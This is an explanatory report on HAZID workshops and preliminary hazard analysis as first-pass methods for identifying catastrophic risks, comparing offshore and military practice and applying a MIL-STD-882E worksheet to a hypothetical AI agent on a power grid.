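# Hazard identification workshops (HAZID) and preliminary hazard analysis as first-pass methods for catastrophic technology risk

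## What hazard identification is and where the two methods come in

Hazard identification is the step in safety engineering where people list the ways a system could cause harm, before they estimate how likely or severe that harm would be. Oil companies do it for offshore platforms, and physicists for particle accelerators. Two methods usually come first, because they need little more than a sketch of the design. A HAZID (short for hazard identification) is a workshop in which a facilitator leads a mixed team through a system and asks what could go wrong. A preliminary hazard analysis is a worksheet that lists hazards with their causes, effects, rough risk ratings and some proposed controls. Researchers have recently asked whether AI companies could use such methods for dangers much larger than those engineers developed them for.

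### The basic terms

A hazard is a condition or source that could lead to harm, such as a car driving down a hill towards a busy crossing. A causal factor turns the hazard into an accident, alone or together with other factors. Here it might be a leak in the brake line, or a small leak together with a driver who ignores the warning light. A control is a measure that prevents an accident, such as a second brake circuit, or limits its consequences, such as a seat belt. The consequence in this example is the collision and the injuries that follow. Risk is the possibility of that harm, described by how likely it is and how severe it would be, so the same leak creates a smaller risk in a car that never leaves a farmyard.

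Official definitions of hazard and risk vary. NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2025), a guidance note from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, defines a hazard as a situation that could harm human health or safety. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018), instead uses the wider term "risk source" and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare this with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. They give Guide 51 priority for advanced AI, where the main aim is to protect human life. This report uses "risk" in that narrower sense from here on.

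The line between a hazard and a causal factor is not fixed. A risk source may have sources of its own, as Koessler and Schuett (2023) note in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of methods that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence could borrow from other industries. A mechanic may treat a leaking brake line as the hazard and corrosion as a causal factor, while a road planner may treat the leak as one causal factor among many. The number of hazards on two teams' lists is therefore comparable only if both teams drew the line in the same place.

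### The three steps of risk assessment

ISO divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Identification means finding, recognising and describing risks. Analysis means trying to understand each risk's sources, likelihood and consequences, and how well the existing controls work. Evaluation means comparing the results with criteria set beforehand and deciding whether to do nothing further, study the risk more closely, keep the present controls, consider new ones or rethink the objective. For the car, someone first writes down "loss of brake pressure on a slope". Someone then works out how often brake lines leak and whether the handbrake would hold. Finally, somebody with authority decides whether the risk is acceptable. Changing the car comes afterwards, in the step ISO calls risk treatment. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition of the standard in 2023 and it remains current,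 though an ISO committee is reviewing a draft of its replacement.

HAZID and preliminary hazard analysis belong mainly to the first step, and Koessler and Schuett list both among techniques for identifying risks. Preliminary hazard analysis also involves a little analysis and evaluation, because it includes ratings of severity and likelihood. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), which adapts the method to fairness, treats those ratings as a preliminary basis for choosing which hazards deserve further attention. HAZID teams tend to leave such estimates for later. *Can We Identify Potential Major Hazards?* (Crawley, Grant and Green, 1992), an early account of HAZID in the offshore industry, assigns the estimates of frequency and consequence to the leader and the secretary, who would normally make them outside the sessions.

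### Why an omission carries through

Under the Australian offshore rules that NOPSEMA enforces, an operator must identify all hazards that could cause a major accident event, then assess in detail the risk of "each of those hazards", then identify the control measures that will reduce "that risk" as far as is reasonably practicable. Each duty refers back to the one before, so if a hazard is missed in the first step, nobody has to estimate its likelihood or find a control for it, and the operator can do all the later work well without addressing it.

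Suppose a plant has twenty hazards and the team lists eighteen. The study's completeness, the share of real hazards that the team found, is 90 per cent. Total expected harm is the sum of each hazard's probability multiplied by its severity, but the analysts can only include the eighteen hazards on their list, so the other two count as zero. If those two account for half of the real expected harm, even a flawless analysis of the other eighteen gives half the true figure. A study can therefore find most of the hazards and still greatly underestimate the harm, especially when the missing hazards are the severe ones.

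Wrong estimates are easier to deal with than missing hazards, because a reviewer can question a probability that is in the table but will notice a missing hazard only by thinking of it independently.

Engineers have further chances to find hazards they missed, since ISO describes risk management as iterative in practice. NOPSEMA wants operators to repeat hazard identification when they modify a facility, when they discover a deficient control, after a major accident or dangerous occurrence, and at set intervals. But some of those occasions arise only after something has gone wrong. That is tolerable, if grim, in an industry that has many similar installations and can learn from each accident. It is much less useful for the largest risks. Koessler and Schuett observe that catastrophic risks from AI have never materialised and most likely will not do so twice. Developers would have to find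 any hazards they had missed beforehand, or learn of them from smaller incidents.

### A meeting and a document

The most obvious difference between the two methods is that a HAZID is a meeting and a preliminary hazard analysis is a document. A team may spend several days in a HAZID, and an analyst may then use its record sheets to fill in the hazard table of the preliminary hazard analysis. An analyst can also fill in the table from accident reports and interviews, without a meeting.

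Crawley and colleagues, who could not establish where HAZID came from, described it as a study of a layout or concept in which the team assumes that the accident will happen and looks for the conditions that would cause it. The team could not accept "It can not happen" as an answer. By 1992, engineers had used HAZID in some form for more than five years, at first to study how oil well casings fail. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* describes preliminary hazard analysis as a qualitative, top-down procedure that does not require a detailed design. The analyst defines the system, identifies hazardous conditions, failures and actions, and records likely causes, effects and first ideas for mitigation.

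Koessler and Schuett name three sources of hazards for preliminary hazard analysis: past accidents, expert forecasts and brainstorming. Their entry for HAZID mentions a workshop and gives brainstorming as an example of what happens in it. The two methods probably differ less in practice. Crawley and colleagues took many of their guidewords (prompts such as "fire" or "loss of containment") from standard hazard checklists and wanted a fairly senior operations person in the room throughout, so the team still drew on experience from earlier plants. Forecasts matter much more in a workshop about a technology whose abilities change from one year to the next than in one about an oil platform, whose designers know roughly what it will do once it is running.

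"Preliminary" means that the document is the first in a series. The *Tau/Charm Factory Accelerator Report* (2013), a design study for a particle accelerator, describes one such series. The project team would begin with a hazards list that rates each risk before any mitigation. During conceptual design, it would develop the list into a preliminary hazard analysis that takes proposed safety features into account. A final hazard analysis would then rate the risks again with those features, and in some cases operating rules, included. The *Deep Underground Science and Engineering Laboratory* (2011) design report sets out a preliminary analysis during the conceptual and preliminary design phases, a full hazard analysis report during final design, and separate analyses of particular tasks from construction onwards.

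The abbreviation PHA is ambiguous. Both of these design reports use it for preliminary hazard analysis, but in the chemical industry it usually stands for process hazard analysis, a broader study of how a plant that handles dangerous substances could suffer a fire, an explosion or a toxic release. United States workplace safety rules require a process hazard analysis for processes that involve highly hazardous chemicals, and a company may choose among several methods to carry it out, including HAZID. A HAZID can therefore provide input to a preliminary hazard analysis or be the method used for a process hazard analysis. To avoid confusion, "preliminary hazard analysis" is written in full below.

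### The techniques that come later

Five more detailed techniques come up repeatedly in the debate about first-pass methods.

- In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team takes a design part by part and looks for deviations from what the designer intended, by combining guidewords such as "no", "reverse" or "early" with quantities such as flow or pressure.
- In an FMECA (failure modes, effects and criticality analysis), engineers list how each part can fail, what the failure would do and how much it would matter.
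- To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from one undesired event and works backwards through its causes, linking them with AND and OR.
- A bow tie analysis produces a diagram with the undesired event in the middle, causes on one side, consequences on the other, and the controls that should interrupt each path.
- In STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), analysts model who or what controls a system and search for control actions that would be unsafe.

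Some of these techniques depend on the first list more than others. A HAZOP or FMECA team starts from the parts of the design and can find a hazard that the first pass missed. Drawing a fault tree or a bow tie requires an undesired event, and Koessler and Schuett describe STPA as reasoning backward from undesired events too. These three give little help in finding an event that the first pass missed.

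Crawley and colleagues illustrated the difference between HAZOP and HAZID with a car's brakes. The HAZOP team examines the hydraulic line, whose purpose is to carry high-pressure fluid to the brakes, and asks for a fully redundant braking system. The HAZID team starts from a wider purpose, to stop the car in a controlled manner, and arrives at diagonal braking, in which each of two circuits works one front wheel and the opposite rear wheel. If one circuit fails, the car can still stop without swerving badly. This teaching example proves little about real studies, and much of the contrast comes from how the purpose is worded at the top of the sheet. Still, the effect of that wording is a fair argument for holding a HAZID early, before anyone has divided the system into parts and given each part a narrow job.

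### Catastrophic risk and frontier AI

For an offshore operator in Australia, a major accident event is one that could kill several people at or near the facility. Catastrophic risk, as Koessler and Schuett use the term, starts at far greater harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and includes human extinction. They describe several routes to such harm. People may deliberately misuse an AI system, the system may do things its developers never wanted, or competition between companies may push all of them to neglect safety. An offshore safety study is limited to a facility and its surroundings, but these routes have no obvious equivalent boundary.

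Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Their generality matters as much as their capability, because a HAZID leader can't write their purpose on one line of a record sheet and ask how they might fail to achieve it, as they could for a brake. Ziosi and colleagues argue that assessors of frontier AI have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and that frameworks for anticipating misuse are still immature. More detailed methods also depend on a clear scope. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), even HAZOP results become questionable when the boundary of the study is too wide or poorly defined.

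There is some evidence that a first pass can identify rare and severe events. Crawley and colleagues reported that six major HAZID studies each identified about 100 major events, most of which would occur once in 1,000 to 100,000 years. In their experience, HAZOP tends to find flaws that show up every 10 to 100 years. These figures come from engineers who were presenting HAZID and did not report how many major events the six teams missed. Koessler and Schuett left both first-pass methods out of their recommendations for AI companies and called preliminary hazard analysis "relatively superficial".

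Deciding between these views requires knowing what a first pass can find, what it misses, and what must follow it. What it misses is the hardest to establish, because nobody has a full list of a new technology's hazards to check the team's work against.

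## How a HAZID workshop is run

### Where the method came from

HAZID filled a gap left by HAZOP, a method that engineers at the chemical company ICI developed after the company recognised in the late 1960s that finding hazards took a detailed and structured approach. A HAZOP team works from piping and instrument diagrams, so it can't start until the design is fairly advanced. By then, big choices such as where to put the living quarters are expensive to change. Crawley and colleagues complained in 1992 that the search for rarer and larger accidents could be haphazard and depended heavily on the design team's background.

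Layout matters a great deal offshore. Crawley and colleagues estimated that land onshore cost about £5 a square metre and deck space about £2,000, so designers stacked production plant on as many as six decks, alongside the equivalent of a hotel, a heliport and a power station. Workers fleeing a fire onshore can reach the perimeter fence in any direction, but on a platform the lifeboats are close to the fire and the sea is all around. HAZOP covers what happens inside the process, and HAZID covers what happens outside it and between systems. By 1992 engineers had used HAZID on a new oil and gas installation at the design stage, on several existing ones and on a number of diving support vessels.

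Regulation gave companies a reason to pay for such studies. British rules of 1984 for hazardous industrial sites already required manufacturers to show that they had identified their major accident hazards. Wang's *Offshore safety case approach and formal safety assessment of ships* describes how serious accidents at sea were followed by a "goal setting" approach, under which the regulator sets the goal and the operator shows how it will meet it in a document called a safety case. According to the foreword to a guide by Spouge (1999), Britain and Norway were the first to require quantitative risk assessments in safety cases, at a time when there were no standard reference works and operators and consultants held most of the expertise. Operators had to identify possible accidents before they could quantify the risks. Crawley and colleagues recommended HAZID for identifying them, and the safety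 case rules probably did much to make it common.

### Objectives, guidewords and drawings

The 1992 procedure starts with one or two half-day meetings between the leader and a client who knows the installation well. They write down the safety objectives, which may apply everywhere, such as giving people a way to escape, or only to one place, such as keeping the air breathable in a safe haven.

Next they draw up the guidewords. In *Identification of Hazards*, a later set of teaching notes, Crawley derives them by repeatedly asking what could defeat an objective. If the objective is to keep a structure standing, the first answers are overload, degradation and soil failure. Overload might come from new equipment, a poor specification, snow or ice, an earthquake or a dropped object. Each cause leads to more specific questions, such as whether the designer allowed for icing. For a process plant,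 the finished list typically fills two pages. The 1992 list for a chemical reactor included "exotherms" (reactions that give off heat), "toxicity" and "cleaning / inspection", and a drilling study might add "shallow gas".

Two people have therefore done much of the hazard identification before the team meets. Crawley ranks the guidewords as the most important feature of a study, ahead of the balance and experience of the team. He also insists that they only start a discussion, whereas people using a checklist assume that somebody has already thought of every type of hazard. NOPSEMA made the same distinction in the 2012 edition of its guidance, recommending guidewords because they give focus without limiting the options as much as a checklist does. In practice the difference may be smaller, because a team with two pages of prompts to get through has less time for anything that is not on them.

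HAZID can use less detailed drawings than HAZOP. The team works from layout drawings, in plan and elevation, that show the major equipment, escape routes, lifeboats and firefighting stations. Participants mark on them how a hazard could begin and spread. Crawley and colleagues found simple block layouts just as useful as finished drawings, so a workshop can be held early. NOPSEMA, however, lists an incomplete or inaccurate description of the facility as a pitfall. The two positions are compatible if what the rough drawing shows is correct and the secretary records every question it leaves open, to be answered later.

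### The team and the sessions

The core team in 1992 consisted of the leader, the secretary, someone from the client's safety group and a fairly senior operations person. Other members changed with the subject, so a drilling engineer might attend for the wells and a structural engineer for the supporting structure. Too many changes slow the work, because each newcomer needs an hour or two to catch up. In his later notes, Crawley suggests three to six members plus a facilitator and a scribe. For an older installation, he wants a senior operator who knows the "tricks of the process", meaning how it really has to be run.

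Australian law also requires operators to show NOPSEMA that workers took part in developing the safety case. NOPSEMA advises operators to weigh what people say in a workshop by their working knowledge, not their rank. Operators may hire an outside facilitator but should not outsource the whole job. NOPSEMA also warns against letting one person or group dominate. It expects discussion to bring up hazards that well-informed individuals would overlook. Psychologists have tested this assumption in experiments on brainstorming.

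Crawley and colleagues limited sessions to three hours because the work is tiring, and recommended two a day in blocks of three days. A typical study took 6 to 20 days, or 36 to 120 hours of meetings. For six people, that is 216 to 720 hours of staff time.

At the start of a study, the leader explains the objectives, the team members describe their expertise, and a senior client representative explains the process from start to finish. The team then reviews the purpose, capacity and potential for harm of each major item of equipment in one area. This takes about an hour, and the first session often produces little.

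The leader then introduces the guidewords and asks how each safety objective could fail. Suppose the guideword is "dropped object" and the drawing shows a crane above a gas pipe, which a falling container could break. The leader asks "then what happens?", and someone points out that the gas could drift to a generator and ignite. The leader asks again, and someone else notices that the fire would cut off the route to the lifeboats. Crawley and colleagues wanted the leader to keep asking because rare and severe accidents usually need several causes at once. The leader also has to keep people on the subject without stifling them, and notice when they are getting tired.

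The 1992 rule requires the team to assume the accident will happen, but Crawley's later notes add the condition "if it is credible". Somebody then has to decide what is credible, and the team may dismiss accidents that the 1992 rule would have made it consider. NOPSEMA observes that before some major accidents, the operators had never considered the combination of factors involved or had dismissed it as "non-credible". It advises teams to keep such combinations on the list even when they seem to require two unlucky events at once. This advice is closer to the 1992 rule and seems better for very severe hazards, although it makes the list longer and adds to the later work.

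### The record sheet and the car brakes

The secretary turns the discussion into entries on a record sheet. Crawley's notes contain simplified sheets for the car brake example.

| | HAZOP | HAZID, first entry | HAZID, second entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Carry pressurised fluid to the brake cylinder | Stop the car in a controlled manner | Stop the car in a controlled manner |
| Prompt | No pressure | Failure of the brakes | Failure of the brakes |
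| Event | No column | Master cylinder leaks | Hydraulic line leaks |
| Cause | Corrosion | Seal failure | Corrosion or impact |
| Consequence | Loss of braking, crash | Loss of brakes, crash and injury | Loss of brakes, crash and injury |
| Mitigating factors | No column | None entered | A leak from corrosion would probably grow gradually; the driver could use the handbrake |
| Severity | No column | High | High |
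| Frequency | No column | Low | Medium to high |
| Action | Install a separate braking system | Review the reliability of the seal | Consider a segregated braking system |

The HAZOP team looks at one brake line, finds that it could lose pressure and follows the effect forward to a crash. The HAZID team works back from the failure to stop and finds two different leaks that could cause it. A HAZOP team would presumably also have found the leaking seal when it reached the master cylinder, but the HAZID sheet lists both routes to the accident side by side.

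Crawley concludes from the example that extra hardware is not always the answer, but his sheets hardly support that. Both teams propose a second braking system, and neither sheet includes the diagonal layout he recommends. The handbrake is missing from the HAZOP sheet because that sheet has no column for existing protection. Crawley's fuller HAZOP sheet for a petrol pump, elsewhere in the notes, does have one, so the omission is not evidence in favour of HAZID.

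The entry "corrosion" is also too vague by NOPSEMA's standard. The team may need to record where the corrosion can occur, under what circumstances and how fast, and to look for its cause, such as the wrong material or a missed inspection. This detail gives the team something specific to control.

Teams differ on whether to fill in the severity and frequency columns during the workshop. NOPSEMA advises operators of all but very simple facilities not to assess risks while they are still identifying hazards. Crawley gives the same advice for HAZOP, because stopping to assess risks makes the team lose momentum and start to argue. Others do both at once. Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, published a study of floating installations, *Identification of risk factors*, in which a HAZID review covered the risks, the missing barriers and the effect of compensating measures together.

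### After the sessions

Crawley and colleagues allowed about half an hour of quantification for every hour of study, or 18 to 60 hours for a typical study. The leader and the secretary then compared their estimates with tables of criteria. Nobody could remove a possible major hazard from the list without such an estimate. The quantification took less work than a full risk analysis because the team had already described the sequence of events.

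NOPSEMA is stricter about removing hazards. It does not consider a very low likelihood enough reason to drop one, because the estimate often depends on existing controls working well, and controls can deteriorate. Operators should record why they drop a hazard. NOPSEMA also recommends collecting comments from participants in the weeks after a workshop, in case they think of something they missed.

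The results then go into a register. ISO's *Petroleum and natural gas industries* (2016), the second edition of the offshore standard ISO 17776, specifies that the register should list every major accident hazard with its causes and possible consequences, the barriers against it, the performance required of those barriers, and references to the supporting studies. Each action from a study needs an owner, and someone with authority must verify that the owner has completed it or had good reason to reject it. The project team must close every action that design changes can resolve, and the operations team must formally accept the rest before start-up.

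These rules address a weakness in the 1992 studies, where the clients had not acted on everything the teams found. Crawley and colleagues wrote that many of the events needed further assessment or a design change, but did not say how many.

### What the six studies can and cannot prove

The six studies in the 1992 paper each listed about 100 major events, most with estimated return periods of 1,000 to 100,000 years. A return period of 1,000 years means a chance of about 1 in 1,000 in any year. If all 100 events had a return period of 1,000 years, the installation would have a major accident about once every ten years on average. If they all had a return period of 100,000 years, it would have one about every 1,000 years. A platform can therefore be dangerous even when each possible event is rare, which is a good reason to look for rare events.

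The number of hazards a team finds does not show how many it missed. If a platform had 110 major hazards, a team that found 100 of them found 91 per cent. If it had 400, the same team found 25 per cent, but the published result would look the same. Nobody knew the real total for any of the six installations. The consultants from WS Atkins were reporting their own studies, and they did not describe a second team studying the same installation independently, which would have given some idea of what the first had missed.

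Waiting for accidents would be a slow way to find out whether a HAZID workshop had missed serious hazards. A platform that operates for 25 years with 100 hazards, each with a return period of 10,000 years, can expect an average of 0.25 major accidents in its lifetime, so most such platforms would never have one. A clean record would be just as likely if the workshop's list had serious gaps.

The return periods were also estimates, and under the same method the leader and the secretary make them. The six studies support a more modest claim, that a HAZID can get a team to write down rare accidents with several causes. Crawley later called HAZID superior to HAZOP, checklists and peer review used in isolation, but in his notes he supports this with argument and the brake example, and he still recommends HAZOP for piping and instrument diagrams.

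### Current guidance

NOPSEMA expects simple structured brainstorming with guidewords to find "the majority of hazards for many facilities". This is the regulator's judgement, and "majority" could mean any share above half. For a new type of facility, NOPSEMA suggests that a more detailed technique may give greater insight. The 2012 edition described guideword techniques as good at identifying major accident hazards but less detailed than HAZOP. Unstructured brainstorming could find obscure hazards that systematic methods overlook, but NOPSEMA did not want it to replace those methods.

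ISO has become more demanding about complex installations. ISO's *Petroleum and natural gas industries* (2000), the first edition of the standard, suggested HAZID and preliminary hazard analysis for the early stages of design. It treated the judgement of experienced staff as often adequate, but unlikely to be enough on its own for novel systems. For example, it said that experience from calm tropical waters should not generally be the basis for evaluating an Arctic installation. The 2016 edition requires a structured approach for every complex installation, so that the project team overlooks no major accident hazard. It also includes hazard identification in each phase from concept selection to detailed design. Designers of simple platforms may still use checklists from similar ones. The 2016 edition's annex of HAZID guidewords is about 14 pages long, compared with the two pages of the 1992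 procedure.

A longer list covers more of what the industry already knows, but it helps less with a technology that has little history. The 2000 edition acknowledged that checklists offer no creative way to find new hazards where experience is lacking.

### One name for very different exercises

HAZID no longer means only the procedure of 1992. INSB Class' *Guide for Risk Assessment*, from a ship classification society, calls it "a general term" for an exercise that aims to identify hazards and events with potentially significant consequences. NOPSEMA includes HAZOP, checklists and fault trees among its "HAZID techniques", and NOPSEMA's *Safety case guidance notes cross reference* (2025) uses "FSA HAZID" as a label for the legal duty to identify all major accident hazards, whatever method the operator chooses. (FSA stands for formal safety assessment.)

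The term has also spread beyond oil and gas. *Hazard & Operability Study* (2026), a procedure from the Australian electricity company Hydro Tasmania, combines HAZID and HAZOP in one framework for managing risks and opportunities throughout a project, including changes to control and automation systems. Engineers have adapted HAZID to look for gradual change in ageing plants, and researchers have tested short HAZID sessions in mining.

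NOPSEMA asks operators to allow sufficient time for workshops but sets no minimum number of days. INSB Class defines HAZID so broadly that the term covers both a one-hour discussion around a checklist and a 20-day study with 60 hours of quantification, which would take almost seven weeks at three days a week. The criticism that HAZIDs are superficial applies far more to the one-hour discussion. The team on the longer study could still miss the worst hazard, but it would have 120 times as long to think of it, and a reviewer could ask to see the guidewords, the marked drawings and the reasons for every hazard the team dropped.

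## How a preliminary hazard analysis is written

The United States Department of Defense has asked its contractors for preliminary hazard analyses since at least 1977, under the standard MIL-STD-882. Researchers have used the standard's worksheet and rating scales for AI, although the department developed them for weapons, vehicles and other military equipment.

### The military standard

The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), or 882A, is the second edition of a standard first issued in 1969. It sets out four analyses: preliminary, subsystem, system, and operating and support. The preliminary analysis comes first, while the department is still comparing alternative concepts, and provides the framework for the others. It is meant to identify the safety-critical areas, evaluate the hazards and set the safety criteria for the design. Contractors could write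 it as a narrative, a chart or a logic model. Under 882A, fuel in the wrong place is a hazard but the fuel itself is not, so the analyst has to describe a situation instead of just naming a dangerous substance.

The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), or 882C, divides the first pass into two tasks, the preliminary hazard list (Task 201) and the preliminary hazard analysis (Task 202). In 2000 the department replaced this prescriptive edition with 882D, which Walker (2012) summed up as "What, not how" in a conference presentation titled *MIL-STD-882E*. The department restored the task descriptions in *System Safety* (2012), or 882E, after government and industry asked for them back.

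882E remains in use with light amendments. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, dates Change 1 to 27 September 2023 and lists it as the most current version. In May 2026, the Department of the Air Force (2026) still based the safety rules for its Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, on 882E with Change 1. A speaker at a 2023 conference of the National Defense Industrial Association pointed out that 882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. DeLuca and Vega (2024), two Pentagon officials, reported in their presentation *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group's parent group could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or switching to a non-government one, and 882F would follow only with higher approval.

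Defence contractors have to write a preliminary hazard analysis only if their contract specifies it. If a contract cites MIL-STD-882E without naming any tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements are mandatory. Under those requirements, the contractor must still identify hazards and assess their risks, but does not have to follow Task 202, the preliminary hazard analysis task.

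### From a list to an analysis

For Task 201, the contractor examines the concept early in development and lists the hazards inherent in it. The contractor also reviews records of similar and older systems, including accident reports, earlier safety analyses, test documents and disposal plans. Each entry needs only a brief description of the hazard and its causal factors, with no rating.

Task 202 adds the ratings and the first ideas for controls. The Department of Defense gives contractors twenty topics to consider, including energy sources, incompatible materials, connections to other systems, emergency procedures, human error and bought-in products. Contractors must then rate every hazard for severity and probability using the "best available data", including accident data from similar systems. They must do this even for a system with no close predecessor, where the data may be very poor.

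For software, the department names four kinds of dangerous behaviour: an unintended command, a missing command, a command or response at the wrong time, and one of the wrong magnitude. These resemble the unsafe control actions in STPA, which Koessler and Schuett describe as missing, unsafe in their context, badly timed, or continued for too long or too briefly. A careful preliminary hazard analysis therefore covers some of the same questions as STPA, but it lacks the control model that shows the analyst where to ask them.

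The contractor must also propose controls in a fixed order of preference. The best option is a design without the hazard. If that is not feasible, the contractor should change the design to reduce the risk, then consider protective devices, then warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and contractors should avoid relying on these alone for hazards in the two highest severity categories.

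### The worksheet

Under 882E, the results go into a hazard tracking system, a database that contractors maintain throughout the system's life. It includes details a simple table tends to omit, such as the software version, the person responsible for each action, the method for verifying each control, and the title and organisation of the official who accepted the risk.

The Department of the Air Force lists the typical entries for Arnold in order. After a title and a description of the system, the analyst records the phase of use, the exposure period, the hazard, its causes, its effects, the controls, the ratings and any further recommendations. The analyst records phases separately because maintenance and normal operation can lead to different accidents. Effects on people, equipment, downtime and the environment also need separate entries, since a control that protects one may not protect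 another.

The exposure period is easy to overlook, but the Air Force calls a probability that lacks one "without meaning". An accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year has about a 1 in 50 chance over twenty years. Two analysts who agree completely about a hazard could still rate it differently if one is thinking of a year and the other of the system's whole life.

882E distinguishes three ratings for the same hazard. The initial risk is the first assessment, kept on record as a baseline. The target risk is the level the programme manager plans to reach with controls. The event risk applies to a particular version of the system during a particular test or deployment. The department dropped the older term "residual mishap risk" from 882E, according to NDIA slides, though the Air Force still uses "residual risk" at Arnold. In a preliminary hazard analysis, the rating after controls can only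 be a target, because nobody has built or tested the controls yet.

### The rating scales

An accident belongs to a severity category if it meets any one of the criteria in that row.

| Category | Death, injury or illness | Environmental harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to just under $10 million |
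| 3 Marginal | Harm that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Harm that costs no working days | Minimal | Less than $100,000 |

The risk matrix combines these categories with six probability levels. The descriptions here apply to a single item, such as one vehicle, and the standard has a parallel set for a whole fleet.

| Probability over the item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
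|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable: so unlikely that one can assume it may not occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
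| F Eliminated: cannot occur | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

A hazard that could kill someone and is likely to do so sometime gets the code 1C, which is rated High. Level E generally means a probability below one in a million. Level F is only for hazards that are no longer present, and no amount of training or protective equipment justifies assigning it.

In 1977, the Department of Defense considered it generally impossible to assign a numerical probability to a hazard early in design, and thought severity alone would usually be enough to set priorities at that stage. Under MIL-STD-882E, contractors estimate both severity and probability from the start, so a weak guess about probability can lower the priority of a severe hazard before anyone has studied it.

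### An AI agent on a power grid

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to switch transmission lines on a regional power grid. The agent reads sensor data and sends commands to circuit breakers, which connect or disconnect the lines. Copies of the same agent run the neighbouring grids. When one line goes out of service, its power shifts to others. If those overload, protective equipment disconnects them too, and a blackout can spread.

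The worksheet below covers twenty years of normal operation. Its ratings and death tolls are invented for illustration.

| Hazard | Causal factors | Effect | Initial rating | Control | Remaining risk (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can reconnect a line while a crew is repairing it | The maintenance record is out of date; the agent needs the line to relieve an overload | Electrocution of one worker | 1C, High | An interlock that blocks reconnection while the crew holds its key | 1D, Serious |
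| The agent can disconnect a line when the others have no spare capacity | A sensor is faulty; hot weather reduces the capacity of the other lines | Regional blackout, with deaths among people who depend on powered medical equipment | 1B, High | A separate program that simulates each command and blocks any that would cause an overload | 1D, Serious |
| Copies of the agent can disconnect many lines on several grids at once | All copies share a flaw; very cold weather raises demand | Blackout of several weeks across a continent, with ten million deaths | 1E, Medium | A hardware limit on how many lines each copy can disconnect in an hour | 1E, Medium |

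The analyst could find the danger to the repair crew by asking what would happen if the agent sent an unintended command. A death puts the accident in category 1, and the accident seems likely to happen sometime over twenty years of repairs, so the initial rating is 1C. The company could eliminate the hazard by never letting the agent reconnect lines, but it wants the agent to restore power quickly, so the analyst proposes an interlock. The interlock makes the accident less likely but no less deadly, so only the probability level changes.

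An obvious control for the regional blackout is to have a human dispatcher approve every command. The Department of the Air Force puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1, so an analyst at Arnold who relies on a person for a major control can't rate the accident below level C. The dispatcher's approval would lower the blackout from 1B to 1C, but both are High. The simulation program might justify level D, but only if it uses its own measurements. If it relies on the same faulty sensor as the agent, it will approve the same bad command, and the worksheet doesn't require the analyst to check whether they share a sensor.

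Accident records from older grids would probably suggest the first two hazards. They would be much less useful for identifying the risk that copies of one agent make the same mistake at once. The analyst would have to infer that hazard from the prompt about connections to other systems. The probability of that accident, just under one in a million, is also the least reliable number in the example, because no grid has a history of using such agents on which to base an estimate.

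None of the three rows covers sabotage. The Department of Defense defines a mishap, its term for an accident, as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. An analyst who followed that definition literally could leave out an attacker who feeds the agent false readings, although the resulting blackout would be just as bad. The worksheet needs a wider scope to cover deliberate misuse of AI.

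Some researchers have adapted the worksheet accordingly, including in OpenAI's 2022 hazard analysis of its code-writing model Codex. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adds columns for the area of application, the users or agents involved, the vector through which harm arises and the protected characteristics of those affected. Its "critical" severity category includes manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination that may lead to mental or physical harm. These additions would help an analyst notice more kinds of harm, but the highest severity category still includes a single death.

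### The analyses that follow

882E lists eight more analyses after Task 202, and a contract may require any of them. In Task 203, the contractor turns the proposed controls into design requirements and decides how to verify each one. For the grid, "block any command that would cause an overload" would become part of the software specification, with a test to verify it.

Task 204 covers subsystems, including component failures, timing errors and human mistakes. An analyst might ask what the simulation program does when its data arrive late. Task 205 covers the integrated system, particularly failures that happen together or share a cause, so it should reveal a sensor that both the agent and the simulation program rely on. Task 206 covers operating and maintenance procedures, such as how the repair crew handles its key. The remaining four tasks cover health, functions, systems of systems and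 the environment.

The Department of Defense asks contractors to look for "previously unidentified hazards" in both Task 204 and Task 205, so it evidently expects the first pass to miss some. A developer that stops after the preliminary worksheet has completed only the first step of the military procedure. The later steps could be difficult to apply to a large AI model, though, because a subsystem analysis relies on parts with specified functions, and the model has few such parts inside it.

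### The ceiling of the matrix

Compare the continental blackout with an accident that would kill one worker and is equally unlikely. Over the twenty years, each has a probability of just under one in a million, or roughly 10⁻⁶. The expected deaths differ enormously:

- one death: 10⁻⁶ × 1 = 0.000001 expected deaths
- ten million deaths: 10⁻⁶ × 10,000,000 = 10 expected deaths

The second figure is ten million times the first, yet both accidents fall in cell 1E and count as Medium. An equally unlikely injury that makes someone miss one day of work also counts as Medium.

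The matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. The danger to the repair crew was rated High before the interlock, with about one expected death over twenty years. The continental blackout is rated Medium, with ten expected deaths. Anyone who works from High to Low would deal with the smaller expected loss first.

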